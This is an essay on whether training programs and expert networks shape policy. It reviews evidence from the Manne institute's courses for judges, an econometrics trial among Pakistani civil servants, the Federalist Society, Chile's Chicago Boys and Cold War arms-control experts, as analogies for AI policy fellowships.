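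After attending, appeals judges also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labor and environmental agencies. Trial judges who had attended sent convicted defendants to prison about 6 percentage points more often. The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes, but smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero for drug offenses. This fits what the judges heard, because one of the lecturers, Milton Friedman, argued for legalizing drugs. The institute's curriculum did not emphasize criminal law, so the judges had apparently taken the general idea that people commit fewer crimes when the expected penalty is higher and applied it to sentencing themselves. If a course in AI policy works the same way, it could affect decisions on bills that no one discussed in class.

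To estimate the overall size of the effect, Ash and colleagues used a smaller set of economic cases in which experts had labeled each vote liberal or conservative. Their most cautious estimate is that attendance raised the share of conservative votes by 5 percentage points. Before the course, 46 percent of these judges' votes were conservative, so the course could have changed the other 54 percent, and 5 divided by 54 gives a persuasion rate of about 9 percent. An earlier study estimated Fox News's persuasion rate for Republican voting at 11.6 percent. Because 40 percent of judges attended, the 5-point effect would have raised the conservative share of votes across the judiciary by 2 points, a tenth of the rise in conservative voting between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s.

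Some judges may have been turning against the regulatory agencies before they signed up, because their decisions drifted in that direction in the three years before attendance. The drift disappears under several alternative analyses, but the researchers could not rule out that the course reinforced a change already under way. The appeals court findings on language and on the agencies also depend on giving each judge equal weight in each year, and do not hold when busier courts and years count for more. The finding on prison sentences holds either way. Because the comparison group eventually took the course too, the study measures effects in the first few years better than in the long run. It also gives no estimate for judges who would never have gone.

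The institute invited economists of different politics, among them the liberal Paul Samuelson. But George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled little real balance, because the liberals had to teach subjects unfamiliar to them. "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous," Priest wrote. A mixed list of speakers is therefore weak evidence that a course is balanced. Anyone checking a fellowship's syllabus should look at which subjects each speaker was asked to cover.

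### The econometrics trial in Pakistan

In Pakistan, a true lottery decided which training new civil servants received. Each year about 15,000 people take the examination for the country's elite civil service, and about 200 pass. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, worked with the academy that trains these new officials, whom they call deputy ministers although they are career civil servants. The academy had never let outsiders assign training at random, but it agreed to do so when the pandemic moved its classes online.

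In October 2020 the officials chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to how economists separate cause from correlation, and a self-help book. A lottery then decided which book each person received, with the odds tilted toward the one they had chosen. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of studying a subject from interest in it by comparing officials who had wanted the same book but received different ones. Everyone wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarizing the book and one applying it to their work. They later watched a lecture by one of its authors and discussed it. Both groups did the same amount of work and received attention and prizes, so the difference between them comes from what they studied.

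The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* reports that, after the book and essays, officials in the econometrics group rated the importance of quantitative evidence 0.9 points higher than the other group, which averaged 2.7 on a five-point scale. After the lecture and discussion, the difference was 1.5 points. The econometrics group's opinion of qualitative evidence did not change. They also scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher on the academy's own examinations in public policy and research methods.

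About six months after the books went out, the researchers asked the officials to choose between treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms and building school computer labs, a decision that officials of similar rank faced at the time. They then showed everyone a summary of a randomized trial in which deworming had raised earnings by 13 percent twenty years later. Support for deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent among the officials trained in econometrics and barely changed among the others. The shift came from officials who had expected a smaller benefit than the trial found, which is consistent with learning from the evidence. The researchers had recommended the computer labs beforehand, so an official who wanted to please them would have chosen the labs.

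The course changed what Haas, in his work on epistemic communities, calls notions of validity. The officials became willing to spend more on randomized trials and less on studies that showed only a correlation, but they valued a senior bureaucrat's advice as much as before. A course can therefore affect which policies an official supports by changing what the official accepts as a good reason, even if it doesn't recommend any policy.

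In slides on the same experiment, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) report that a year after the training, officials in the econometrics group were twice as likely in their real work to recommend funding for policies backed by a randomized trial, and recommended three times as much money. They found no difference for policies without such evidence.

That result is narrower than it sounds. The policy with trial evidence was deworming, whose benefits the researchers had themselves described to the officials, and the comparison policies were renovations of schools and orphanages. The sample was 190 people from a single year's intake. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) publicly registered their hypotheses about these budget requests in December 2022. But Mehmood (2022) had already reported the doubling and tripling in a conference abstract that June, so the registration cannot show that the team chose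 this outcome before seeing the data. The lottery still makes the trial good evidence that the course changed how officials judged research. How much it changed government spending is less certain. The team planned a second trial, with tax officers, partly to see whether training would also change policy there.

*Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026), a later working paper on an online course in behavioral economics, randomly assigned officials in Latin America and the Caribbean to take a short test before or after the course. Those tested afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, a large effect on knowledge, but the paper leaves the effect on policy to further research. Most teachers would expect good test scores from a competent course on any subject. The Manne and Pakistan studies are unusual because they followed the students back to work.

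### Alumni ties and the Federalist Society

After the Manne institute's two-week program, its parent center mailed the judges material and invited them to later events. Among judges appointed by Republicans, those who had attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers that American law students founded in 1982. The Society is probably the best-studied American example of influence through alumni.

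The Federalist Society holds debates and conferences. It does not lobby Congress, endorse candidates or bring lawsuits, but its members influence policy through their own jobs. *Understanding Federalist Society Network Influence* (Hollis-Brusky, 2015) counted more than 40,000 people connected to the Society, a quarter of them students. Steven Calabresi, a co-founder, told Hollis-Brusky that the goal was "a network of alumni who have been shaped in a particular way". He added that members who entered government had tended to push policy in a libertarian and conservative direction.

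Such a network works most directly through hiring, because a member who reaches a senior post can bring in others. Lee Liberman, another founder, became deputy counsel to President George H. W. Bush and reportedly had a large role in choosing his judges. In a history of the conservative legal movement, the political scientist Steven Teles argued that voters' demand for legal change is not enough without trained people to carry it out. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, considered this the book's most important finding. By one count in Oregon State University's *Actors in the Judicial Process*, about 30 percent of federal appeals judges are now active members of the Society.

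Referrals influence hiring less directly. Someone filling a post usually cannot judge an unknown applicant's ability or convictions, and will trust a person who can. Hollis-Brusky's interviewees treated even one appearance on the program of a national conference as an important credential and a sign of real commitment. Supreme Court justices rely on similar signals when they hire clerks, the young lawyers who assist them for a year. Professors, lower-court judges and former clerks recommend and informally screen applicants, which, SCOTUSblog notes, tends to keep candidates within existing ideological and institutional networks. This can happen without anyone excluding outsiders on purpose, because people recommend those they have met, as Dana does when she recommends a new fellow for her old job.

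Members also pass each other information and arguments. The Society publishes a bibliography of conservative and libertarian legal scholarship and has done much to develop originalism, the theory that judges should read the Constitution according to its original meaning. *It's the Network* (Hollis-Brusky, 2013) traced members' ideas into the Supreme Court's opinions in twelve cases about the division of power within American government. The ideas reached the opinions most successfully where the Court moved furthest from its earlier rulings. Judges must give written reasons, so a judge who abandons precedent needs new ones. A legislative office facing its first AI bill doesn't have to publish its reasoning, but it also has few arguments of its own.

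Lastly, a network gives its members people they want to impress. Conservatives had long complained that justices appointed by Republicans drifted left to win approval from the Washington press and social elite. The Society gave the justices another group to impress, and its members criticize and praise them at conferences and in print. Calabresi believed this "absolutely" helped keep conservative justices in check, though as a founder of the Society he is hardly a neutral witness. Similarly, a former policy fellow who drafts a bill might want to keep the respect of people from the old cohort, who will read it and know who wrote it.

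None of this shows how many rulings would have gone the other way without the Society. Hollis-Brusky traces how the network shaped the content of opinions, and expressly does not define influence as the power to change justices' votes. Selection is a serious rival explanation, because most people who join the Society already hold conservative views. Another is that Republican presidents would still have wanted conservative judges without the Society. The Society may have made those judges better prepared and more consistent without increasing their number.

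Hollis-Brusky also declined to call the Federalist Society an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because evidence can refute a claim about ozone more readily than a reading of the Constitution. Hollis-Brusky instead coined the term *political epistemic network* for a group of experts who share a contested interpretation and deliberately place one another in positions of power. When findings go against such a group, it adapts its arguments and keeps trying rather than withdrawing. Whether an AI fellowship's alumni are more like the ozone scientists or the Society depends partly on what they do when a predicted danger fails to appear.

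### From judges to junior staff

A federal appeals judge's ruling is almost always final, and a trial judge personally decides whether someone goes to prison. Dana writes a memo, which the senator may ignore. Party leaders may already have settled the matter, or a colleague may rewrite the bill. She also has far less power than the Chicago-trained economists who ran Chilean ministries. The share of decisions a course changes through a junior aide is roughly the chance that it changes the aide's advice multiplied by the chance that the new advice changes what the office does. If, to use invented numbers again, a course changed the advice in one case out of ten and the office followed the new advice in one of every five such cases, the course would alter 2 percent of decisions. For a judge passing sentence, the second chance is close to one.

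The data on judges offer some support for the idea that training matters more where officials have more freedom. An early draft of the Manne study, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017), reported that judges who had attended the training gave sentences 20 percent longer than other judges did after the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* loosened the federal sentencing rules. But the later version estimates a similar lengthening while the strict rules were still in force, though that estimate depends on the method.

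Supreme Court clerks resemble Dana more closely than judges do. They are junior, stay for about a year, work for one powerful person and often write much of the first draft. Ash and colleagues cite research by Adam Bonica and others finding that a change in the ideology of a justice's clerks sometimes shifted the justice's votes. So a junior assistant can affect even a very independent superior. But justices choose their clerks, and the clerks bring their views with them, so this is evidence about placement, not training. Unlike legislators, justices also have no constituents or party whips to answer to. The Federalist Society's record offers little evidence about legislative offices, since people from the federal legislative branch made up only 2 percent of speakers at its national meetings, compared with 13 percent for federal judges.

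Fellowships may influence legislative staff more than the Manne course influenced judges. Dana's fellowship lasts a year, while the Manne course lasted two weeks, and a newcomer to policy probably has fewer settled opinions than a judge with decades on the bench. But Ash and colleagues think economics persuaded judges partly because it is a rigorous discipline whose teachers had academic reputations to protect. AI policy has no comparable body of agreed theory, which may make its teaching less persuasive to a skeptical aide.

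A good course can probably change how a junior aide explains an AI issue and which evidence the aide trusts. It is much less likely to change the legislator's vote. Who gets the post may matter more than what the course taught, particularly in offices that would otherwise have had no AI specialist.

But if Dana becomes a committee's staff director in ten years, she will have much more say over what goes into a bill. A study that ended with her fellowship would miss that influence. The effects of her training might have faded by then. The Manne judges used their new vocabulary less over the years, but their tendency to vote against regulatory agencies lasted longer.

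## The Chicago Boys and economists trained abroad

In the autumn of 1956, Sergio de Castro, a young Chilean, arrived at the University of Chicago to study economics on an American-funded scholarship. In 1975 he became Chile's economy minister, and his associates filled most of the other senior economic posts. Chileans call them the Chicago Boys. Few training programs have produced graduates who later ran a country's economic policy. But these graduates did so under a military dictatorship, so it is hard to tell how much the training achieved.

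### The agreement between two universities

The plan began in 1953 with talks between Albion Patterson, an American aid official in Chile, and Theodore Schultz, who headed Chicago's economics department. Schultz believed that education drove economic growth and wanted to test this in a poorer country. Patterson wanted to counter the economics then dominant in Santiago, where the United Nations commission ECLA recommended tariffs, planning and state-led industry. *Los “Chicago Boys”* (Reinhardt, 2012) quotes an American program for 1959 that promised support for "the Chilean movement toward free enterprise capitalism".

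The Americans first approached the University of Chile, the main public university. Its economists were reluctant to join a department known for favoring free trade and deregulation, according to Econlib's review of *The Chile Project*, a 2023 history by the Chilean economist Sebastian Edwards. The Catholic University of Chile was more willing. Its rector feared that a model school of economics planned at the University of Chile would threaten the Catholic University's independence. In January 1955, the Catholic University's dean of economics, Julio Chaná, wrote to Patterson that development should come "essentially through the initiative of private capital", and asked for an American partner such as Chicago or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

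Edwards takes the mention of a second university as a sign that the pairing with Chicago was partly accidental. Reinhardt, relying on an interview by the political scientist Juan Gabriel Valdés, reports that Chaná mentioned it only to see how flexible Patterson was. In either case, the Catholic University favored private enterprise before it sent any students to Chicago, so selection had started with the choice of institution.

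Schultz and three other professors, among them Arnold Harberger, visited Santiago in 1955 to arrange the agreement, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Chile Project* (2023). The universities signed it in March 1956, and the American government funded it. The three-year contract was extended until 1964. Afterwards the Rockefeller and Ford foundations paid for scholarships.

This change of funding probably explains why histories give two different numbers of students. The Chilean journalist Daniel Matamala counts 26 between 1956 and 1964, the years of the contract. The other common figure is about 100 for 1957 to 1970, which includes six years of foundation scholarships. In *Friedman's two visits to Chile in context*, Montes also puts the total from the Catholic University at almost a hundred. Most of the students took a master's degree. Only six Chileans earned a doctorate in economics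 at Chicago before 1973, and Milton Friedman, the department's most famous member, supervised just one of them.

### From Chicago to the Catholic University's faculty

Only the best students at the Catholic University could sit the entrance examination for Chicago. The professors looked for reasoning ability, earlier training in economics and good English, and Reinhardt finds no sign that they asked about politics. Even without a political test, the selection could draw on a narrow group. The English requirement favored people like de Castro, who had gone to a bilingual school, and Chileans already in Chicago recommended later candidates. More than 70 percent of the Catholic University's students came from the upper classes, according to The Brooklyn Rail's *The Ratline, Neoliberalism, and the New Right in Chile* (2026).

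At Chicago the students took courses in price theory, money and statistics, and had to apply theory to practical problems. Even a true-or-false question required them to justify the answer. Their professors taught that markets usually work well by themselves and that government intervention deserves suspicion. Harberger, their favorite, would turn up at their rooms around midnight in stressful weeks and take them to a bar called Jimmy's. On one such night Harberger told them that they would change Chile, and they made a pact to transform the Catholic University's economics school, then the country's economic policy, and then the region's. (One of them, Ernesto Fontaine, published this story in 2009, when much of it had come true. De Castro remembered that when another economist told the students they might change their country's destiny, they "died laughing".)

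Many graduates insisted that they had learned a science, not an ideology. Ricardo Ffrench-Davis, another early student, told Reinhardt that he "was conscious of the political bias" when he accepted his scholarship. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a course can teach sound methods while also passing on assumptions about when a government should act. Students who admire the methods may not notice the assumptions.

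The scholarships required the students to return and teach at the Catholic University. De Castro returned in 1958, and by January 1959 four graduates were on the staff. The dean let them change the curriculum as they wished, and by 1964 they and their fellow graduates dominated the faculty. This was probably the program's most important result before the coup, because the department could now teach Chicago economics to students who would never study abroad, and its own graduates helped decide who went to Chicago next.

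### Nearly two decades without power

The group achieved little outside the university. The Hoover Institution, which keeps an archive of interviews with the group's members, finds no direct influence on policy during the program's first two decades. Free trade had little support in Chile, even on the right. In 1969 some of the economists worked on a policy plan for Jorge Alessandri, a conservative presidential candidate, and fell out with the campaign's businessmen, who were unwilling to consider it. *Branding the Chilean nation* (Prieto Larraín, 2011) reports that the campaign discarded the plan. Alessandri lost the 1970 election to Salvador Allende, a Marxist, whose government nationalized the copper industry and most of the banks and fixed more than 3,000 retail prices. Inflation passed 600 percent in 1973.

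In 1972 about ten of the economists expanded the old plan into a document of some 300 pages, which became known as *El Ladrillo*, "the brick". It proposed freer prices and trade and a smaller state, but it did not follow Chicago doctrine entirely. De Castro, its main editor, said it included worker-owned firms, on the Yugoslav model, to win over the centrist Christian Democrats.

Roberto Kelly, a former naval officer, had asked for the plan through Emilio Sanfuentes, a member of the group. De Castro maintained that the others did not know it was for the navy. Edwards thinks they probably had some idea, because there is evidence that all the authors met Kelly's side in a hotel to discuss it.

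The armed forces overthrew Allende on September 11, 1973, and senior officers had copies of *El Ladrillo* the next day. The economists did not take control for another year and a half, and most who joined the government got middle-ranking posts. De Castro, then an adviser to the finance minister, told a delegation of sausage makers within a week of the coup that the state would no longer set their prices. They left astonished and came back offering a lower price, because they assumed he had caught them overcharging.

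General Augusto Pinochet's officers were used to state industries and to giving orders, and expected to manage the economy by command. Businessmen wanted gradual change. The head of intelligence spied on the economists, hoping to convince Pinochet that they only wanted to sell state companies cheaply to private investors, including their friends.

Inflation was still 369 percent in 1974, while oil prices rose and the price of copper, Chile's main export, fell. *Milton Friedman's 1975 Visit and the Shock Treatment*, by Edwards, describes Friedman's hour-long meeting with Pinochet on March 21, 1975. Friedman recommended a "shock treatment" of sudden, deep cuts. Edwards believes the visit tipped the balance against the gradualists, while Montes thinks historians have exaggerated Friedman's direct influence. That year Pinochet gave the finance minister, Jorge Cauas, extraordinary powers and promoted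 de Castro. The government cut spending sharply, lowered tariffs from as much as 94 percent to a uniform 10 percent, and sold most state companies. The economy shrank by almost 13 percent in 1975.

Chile's economy later recovered, and by 1980 ministers were predicting that incomes would double in ten years. Then a debt crisis struck Latin America. The economists in charge recommended doing nothing because they believed the economy would adjust by itself. Output fell by about 15 percent, more than a quarter of workers lost their jobs, and Pinochet asked for de Castro's resignation. Hernán Büchi, finance minister from 1985, followed a more pragmatic version of the program. After civilian rule returned in 1990, center-left governments kept the open economy and the independent central bank, and raised some taxes to pay for social spending.

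The program's influence is easier to establish than its success. *The Influence of Pinochet on the Chilean Miracle* (Escalante, 2022) compared Chile with a weighted average of similar countries and found that Chile's income per person did worse than that average for at least 15 years after the coup.

### What the training supplied and what the dictatorship supplied

| Years | Position of the group | Government | What happened to its program |
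|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1973 | Dominated one economics faculty | Elected | Ignored or rejected |
| 1973–1975 | Mostly middle-ranking officials | Dictatorship | Adopted in part |
| 1975–1982 | Ran economic policy | Dictatorship | Adopted quickly and broadly |
| 1985–1990 | Pragmatists in charge | Dictatorship | Revised and continued |
| After 1990 | Mostly out of office | Elected, center-left | Largely kept, with more social spending |

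The economists had their ideas, their degrees and a university department for years, but elected presidents passed them over, so training alone did not bring their program into government. Dictatorship did not automatically lead to free markets either, since Pinochet hesitated for eighteen months. Prieto Larraín points out that military governments in Brazil and Argentina also began market reforms and then abandoned them.

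The training produced a plan before the crisis and enough people who agreed on it to staff several ministries at once. The dictatorship gave them the power to carry it out and silenced those who would have resisted. It reduced the labor unions to a minimum and ruled without a legislature, so the cuts of 1975 did not need a legislative vote. De Castro said in 1976 that only an authoritarian government could guarantee a person's effective freedom.

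The comparison with Brazil and Argentina suggests that a cohesive team makes reforms last, but Chile differed in other ways too. Allende's government had frightened wealthy Chileans more than any government had frightened the wealthy in neighboring countries, and they were readier to accept sacrifices afterwards. With so few countries to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the team.

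### Transfer of ideas or convenient advisers

The best-known account of the case is Valdés's *Pinochet's Economists*. Valdés, whom Pinochet exiled and who later became Chile's foreign minister, used the archives of the American aid agency and the Ford and Rockefeller foundations to argue that the Chile Project was a transfer of ideology from a rich country to a poorer one. American institutions that wanted to change Chilean economic thinking paid to educate the people who would teach economics there. The graduates came home with what Valdés calls "a sense of mission", seeing themselves as scientists who would bring modern knowledge to a backward society, and they were prepared to act when the coup gave them the opportunity.

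On the rival view, the regime picked advisers who suited it. Pinochet liked the program's anti-communism and the way it weakened the unions. The economists also came to support a long period of military rule because they needed time to complete their reforms. Two business groups with interests in finance and exports, BHC and Cruzat-Larraín, stood to gain from a sudden opening of the economy. Matamala quotes the political scientist Eduardo Silva's finding that the leading economists all had personal or business ties to one or the other.

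A left-wing essay in The Brooklyn Rail emphasizes what some of the Chicago Boys believed before they left Chile. Miguel Kast, who became a minister and then president of the central bank, had been a leader of *gremialismo*, a far-right student movement at the Catholic University, before he went to Chicago on a Ford scholarship. His training there may have added economic ideas to a political outlook he already had.

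Valdés gives the better account of where the program came from, but the rival view better explains why Pinochet accepted it. Neither the officers nor most businessmen had wanted free trade, so they can't simply have hired people to recommend what they already believed. Jaime Guzmán, the founder of *gremialismo* and one of Pinochet's closest advisers, thought at first that society should be organized through professional and other corporate bodies. He came to support free markets after the coup, though he never studied at Chicago. He also expected markets to weaken the political parties he disliked, which made the new ideas easier to accept. The economists could persuade powerful people, but this was much easier when their conclusions suited those people's aims.

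### Piñera and the economists of the opposition

As labor minister, José Piñera created Chile's private pension system, one of the regime's most radical reforms. Most accounts place him among the Chicago Boys, although he earned his doctorate at Harvard. Cauas and Büchi had studied at Columbia. Prieto Larraín includes all three in the group because they shared its view of markets.

The label "Chicago Boy" could still fit Piñera. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Edwards ties it to the Catholic University, where students typically took a first degree before going to Chicago. Piñera took his first degree there too, while Chicago graduates dominated the faculty. If he learned their economics in Santiago, the program reached more people than its scholarships suggest. But if he came to his views some other way, historians have put him in the group because of what he believed. The claim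 that the Chicago Boys built Chile's free-market economy would then be partly circular, because people would count as Chicago Boys for helping to build it. A fair test would track everyone who took the training, whatever they went on to do.

That list would include opponents of the regime. Ffrench-Davis, one of the six with a Chicago doctorate, went home intending to adapt what he had learned to Chile's social conditions and to strengthen "progressive forces". In 1976 he helped found CIEPLAN, a research institute in Santiago whose economists criticized the dictatorship's policies. Its leader, Alejandro Foxley, had a doctorate from the University of Wisconsin and became finance minister when democracy returned in 1990. Carlos Massad, who was in the first group of students at Chicago with de Castro, later headed the central bank under the center-left.

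In the dissertation *The Economics Discipline and Profession and U.S. Power in Chile (1930s-1990s)*, Hurtado-Torres (2024) follows the careers of Foxley, Massad and Ricardo Lagos, an economist trained at Duke University who became president in 2000. Hurtado-Torres argues that they adapted and sometimes resisted American ideas, but also concludes that American-style economics became firmly established in Chilean institutions.

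Chile had competing networks of economists who wanted different policies but had learned much the same discipline. This may be one reason the new government changed less in 1990 than its years in opposition had suggested it would. CIEPLAN gave voters a wider choice of policies, but the range of experts either side took seriously may still have narrowed, since economists who had not learned the American style had little place in either network.

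### Chwieroth's study of 29 countries

The political scientist Jeffrey Chwieroth looked for the same kind of influence in 29 emerging markets between 1977 and 1999. *Neoliberal Economists and Capital Account Liberalization in Emerging Markets* (Chwieroth, 2007) examines whether governments were more likely to liberalize the capital account, meaning lift controls on money crossing their borders, when neoliberal economists held office. "Neoliberal" here refers to economists who favor markets over state control.

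Chwieroth built a data set of more than 1,500 policymakers and used each one's professional training as a stand-in for their beliefs. Researchers can look up a minister's degree decades later, but they can seldom find out what the minister privately thought. The method's weakness is obvious in Chile, where coding everyone with a Chicago degree as neoliberal would put Ffrench-Davis in the same category as de Castro. If such errors are random, they will usually make the effect of training look smaller than it is.

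The study extends Haas's idea of an epistemic community. Chwieroth argues that governments opened their borders to capital partly because neoliberal economists had formed a coherent team among the people making policy. One such economist might not be enough. A finance minister who wants to lift capital controls may face a central bank governor who fears that money will flee the country, and the governor can delay the decision for years. If both learned the same economics, they are more likely to agree on the risk and on how to handle it. In Chile between 1975 and 1982, the leading economic officials belonged to the same group.

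However, governments choose ministers for reasons that can also affect policy. A president whose country is short of foreign currency might appoint an American-trained economist to reassure lenders, and lift capital controls for the same reason, whatever the economist advised. Chwieroth therefore also tested whether governments appointed neoliberal economists to gain credibility with investors, to serve political interests or in response to economic conditions. Accounting for these causes makes it possible to estimate the economists' own effect on policy.

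This improves on a simple correlation, but it can only correct for causes that a researcher can measure. If a president has already decided to liberalize and chooses a minister to carry that out, the decision may not appear in the economic data. A record of degrees also cannot separate the effect of training from that of selection. The study does make it less likely that Chile was just an anomaly of Pinochet's rule, but its evidence covers policymakers, not their junior staff.

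### How far the comparison with AI fellowships holds

Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident and officials in Washington have no policy ready. Several former fellows would be in something like the position of the Chicago Boys in 1975 if they already agreed on a detailed bill and worked in the committee and the agency that had to approve it. This could happen even after years without visible influence. An assessment of the Chile Project in 1970 would have found a transformed university department and almost nothing else.

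The comparison fails if the graduates have no common program. The Chilean students spent about two years with the professors of one department, and their contracts required them to return to one faculty. Twelve fellows like those in Dana's cohort, who take a short course and then go to offices with different politics, would have to agree on what the problem was before they could write something like *El Ladrillo* together.

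The comparison also fails because de Castro had power that Dana lacks. He could tell the sausage makers they were free to set their own prices, with no congress to object, while Dana can only advise. Critics of her program can publish freely and take their case to voters at the next election, which CIEPLAN's economists could not do for most of Pinochet's rule.

Chicago-trained graduates, however, took over the Catholic University's economics faculty under elected governments, without needing a dictator. It took about eight years from the first students' departure, because graduates came home to teach and helped choose the students who followed them. The same could happen with an AI fellowship if its former fellows came to write its syllabus, interview its applicants and run the offices that take its graduates.

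## Nuclear arms-control experts in the Cold War

Unlike the Chicago Boys, who carried out their program under a dictator, American experts on nuclear weapons changed policy under elected presidents and also had to persuade Congress. In the late 1950s, a group of physicists, economists and political scientists worked out a theory of how two hostile countries could live with nuclear weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty based partly on that theory. The political scientist Emanuel Adler describes this history in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), which appeared in the same journal issue as Haas's definition of an epistemic community.

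### Why missile defenses could make war more likely

The group called its approach *arms control*. It competed with two older framings of the nuclear problem.

| Framing | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | The weapons themselves | Abolish them |
| Superiority | The Soviet Union | Build more and better weapons than it has |
| Arms control | A war neither side wants, which starts because each fears the other will strike first | Keep the weapons that deter an attack, and limit those that reward striking first |

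The case for arms control starts from the claim that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could protect its people from nuclear war. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached this view in 1957 as staff director of the Gaither study, a review of American defenses for President Eisenhower. He concluded that if the Soviets kept matching American efforts, a major nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people however much the United States spent on defense. Safety therefore had to come from deterrence, in which each government holds back from attacking because it expects a devastating reply.

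A country can retaliate only with the weapons that survive an attack, so a large force that is easy to destroy deters very little. Albert Wohlstetter made this point in influential studies of how vulnerable American bombers and missiles were. He was a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. Vulnerable weapons are also dangerous in a crisis. If each side could disarm the other by firing first, a government that does not want war might attack because it expects to be attacked. Americans are therefore safer if Soviet missiles are hard to destroy, because Soviet leaders are under less pressure to fire first.

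Defending cities against missiles looks harmless, but it can undo this stability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each. A surprise attack destroys 90 percent of the victim's missiles, and each country's defenses can stop 100 warheads. The number of warheads that reach a country then depends on who fires first:

If the other side fires first: 1,000 − 100 = 900 warheads arrive.

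If it fires first itself: (1,000 × 0.10) − 100 = 0 warheads arrive.

The defense barely helps the victim of a surprise attack, but it fully protects the attacker. Both governments can work this out, so each has more reason to fear a first strike by the other. They would probably respond by building more missiles, which is expensive and makes nobody safer. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, called this pattern an "action-reaction phenomenon". In this theory, a defense of missile silos is different because it protects the ability to retaliate.

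Most senior officers found the theory odd. Adler quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg's summary of their difficulty, which was that the theory seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not target Soviet forces, and should not defend its own cities even if it learned how.

### From RAND and Cambridge to the Kennedy administration

Adler describes the spread of these ideas as a kind of evolution. Experts produce a new idea (innovation), politicians choose it over competing ideas (selection), it spreads to other groups and countries (diffusion), and institutions sustain it (persistence).

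The strategist Colin Gray dates the invention of modern arms-control theory to 1958–1960. RAND contributed economists who used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does. Physicists and engineers brought experience from wartime laboratories and from later summer studies for the military. In 1960 many of these people met in seminars in Cambridge, Massachusetts. That fall the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control, and an expanded book version sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies, unusually many for such a specialized book.

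Adler concludes that the arms-control community was a collection of factions that found common ground against shared rivals. Some scientists still hoped for disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure. Others, such as the economist Thomas Schelling, regarded stable deterrence as a sensible goal in itself. Both groups could support the same limits on weapons despite their different long-term goals. The AI safety community has roughly the opposite problem, since its members share a fear but recommend conflicting policies.

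Selection began under Eisenhower, who moved his science advisory committee into the White House after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The historian Richard Pipes, who had no sympathy for the arms controllers, wrote in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* that civilian experts then took part in forming military strategy for the first time. President Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser in 1961, and McNamara hired analysts from RAND. Congress gave arms control a permanent office the same year by creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

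The arms-control experts got their positions through their reputations and acquaintances, not through fellowships, and because a new president wanted fresh ideas about defense. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, they set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

### Soviet scientists and the 1972 treaty

The Soviet government was slower to take an interest. At a conference of experts in Geneva in 1958, Western delegates often expected to persuade the other side by logical argument. RAND analysts wrote in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners seemed indifferent to the approach.

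American and Soviet scientists kept meeting, both at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, and in a smaller group that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led from 1965 to 1975. At the Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defense and the arms race. That November, the Soviet army paraded what looked like a missile for shooting down other missiles. In 1967, McNamara tried and failed to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries should limit such defenses.

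Later that year President Johnson ordered a limited American system, Sentinel. Richard Nixon replaced it in March 1969 with Safeguard, a twelve-site plan to protect missile silos against the Soviets and the population against a small Chinese attack. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, used Nixon's archives to reconstruct what followed. Congressional committees had traditionally relied on the government's own experts to assess weapons, but in March 1969 they began to hear outside scientists. All four former presidential science advisers opposed Safeguard. The Congressional Record of that year's debate includes a warning that the system would provoke an "escalation of the arms race", so the arms controllers' vocabulary had reached the Senate. On August 6 the senators split 50 to 50 on a key vote, and the vice president broke the tie in Safeguard's favor.

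Negotiations with the Soviets began that November. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on May 26, 1972, allowed each country two defended sites, one at its capital and one at a missile field. Two years later the governments reduced this to one site each. The Soviets kept their system around Moscow. The Americans built one in North Dakota, but Congress voted to shut it down in 1975, within days of its completion. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

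### The treaty without the experts

A skeptic could explain Cold War arms control with little reference to experts. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible or destabilizing it seems, and feasibility depends on whether both sides can agree on clear limits and keep to them. By that standard, missile defense was easy to give up because it was expensive and worked badly.

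Spinardi's documents support this view. The Army estimated in one analysis that Safeguard's first phase would save only 20 of about 1,000 missiles in an all-out attack. Bell Laboratories, which stood to gain from building the system as its main contractor, warned the administration in 1970 that Safeguard would meet its specifications but do very little to achieve its military purpose. In January 1971 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, described the government as "justifying a missile defense which won't work".

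Nixon also had other reasons to sign. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the defense official Paul Nitze, Nixon and Kissinger cared little about the details of a deal but wanted one before the 1972 election. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip, though Spinardi doubts that this was his only motive at the start. Kissinger had told Nixon in 1969 that a complete ban on missile defenses was probably not in the American interest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Nixon had been converted to the theory of stable deterrence. Adler himself lists several Soviet motives besides the new ideas, including fear of America's technological lead, a wish for official equality with the United States, and the hope of saving money.

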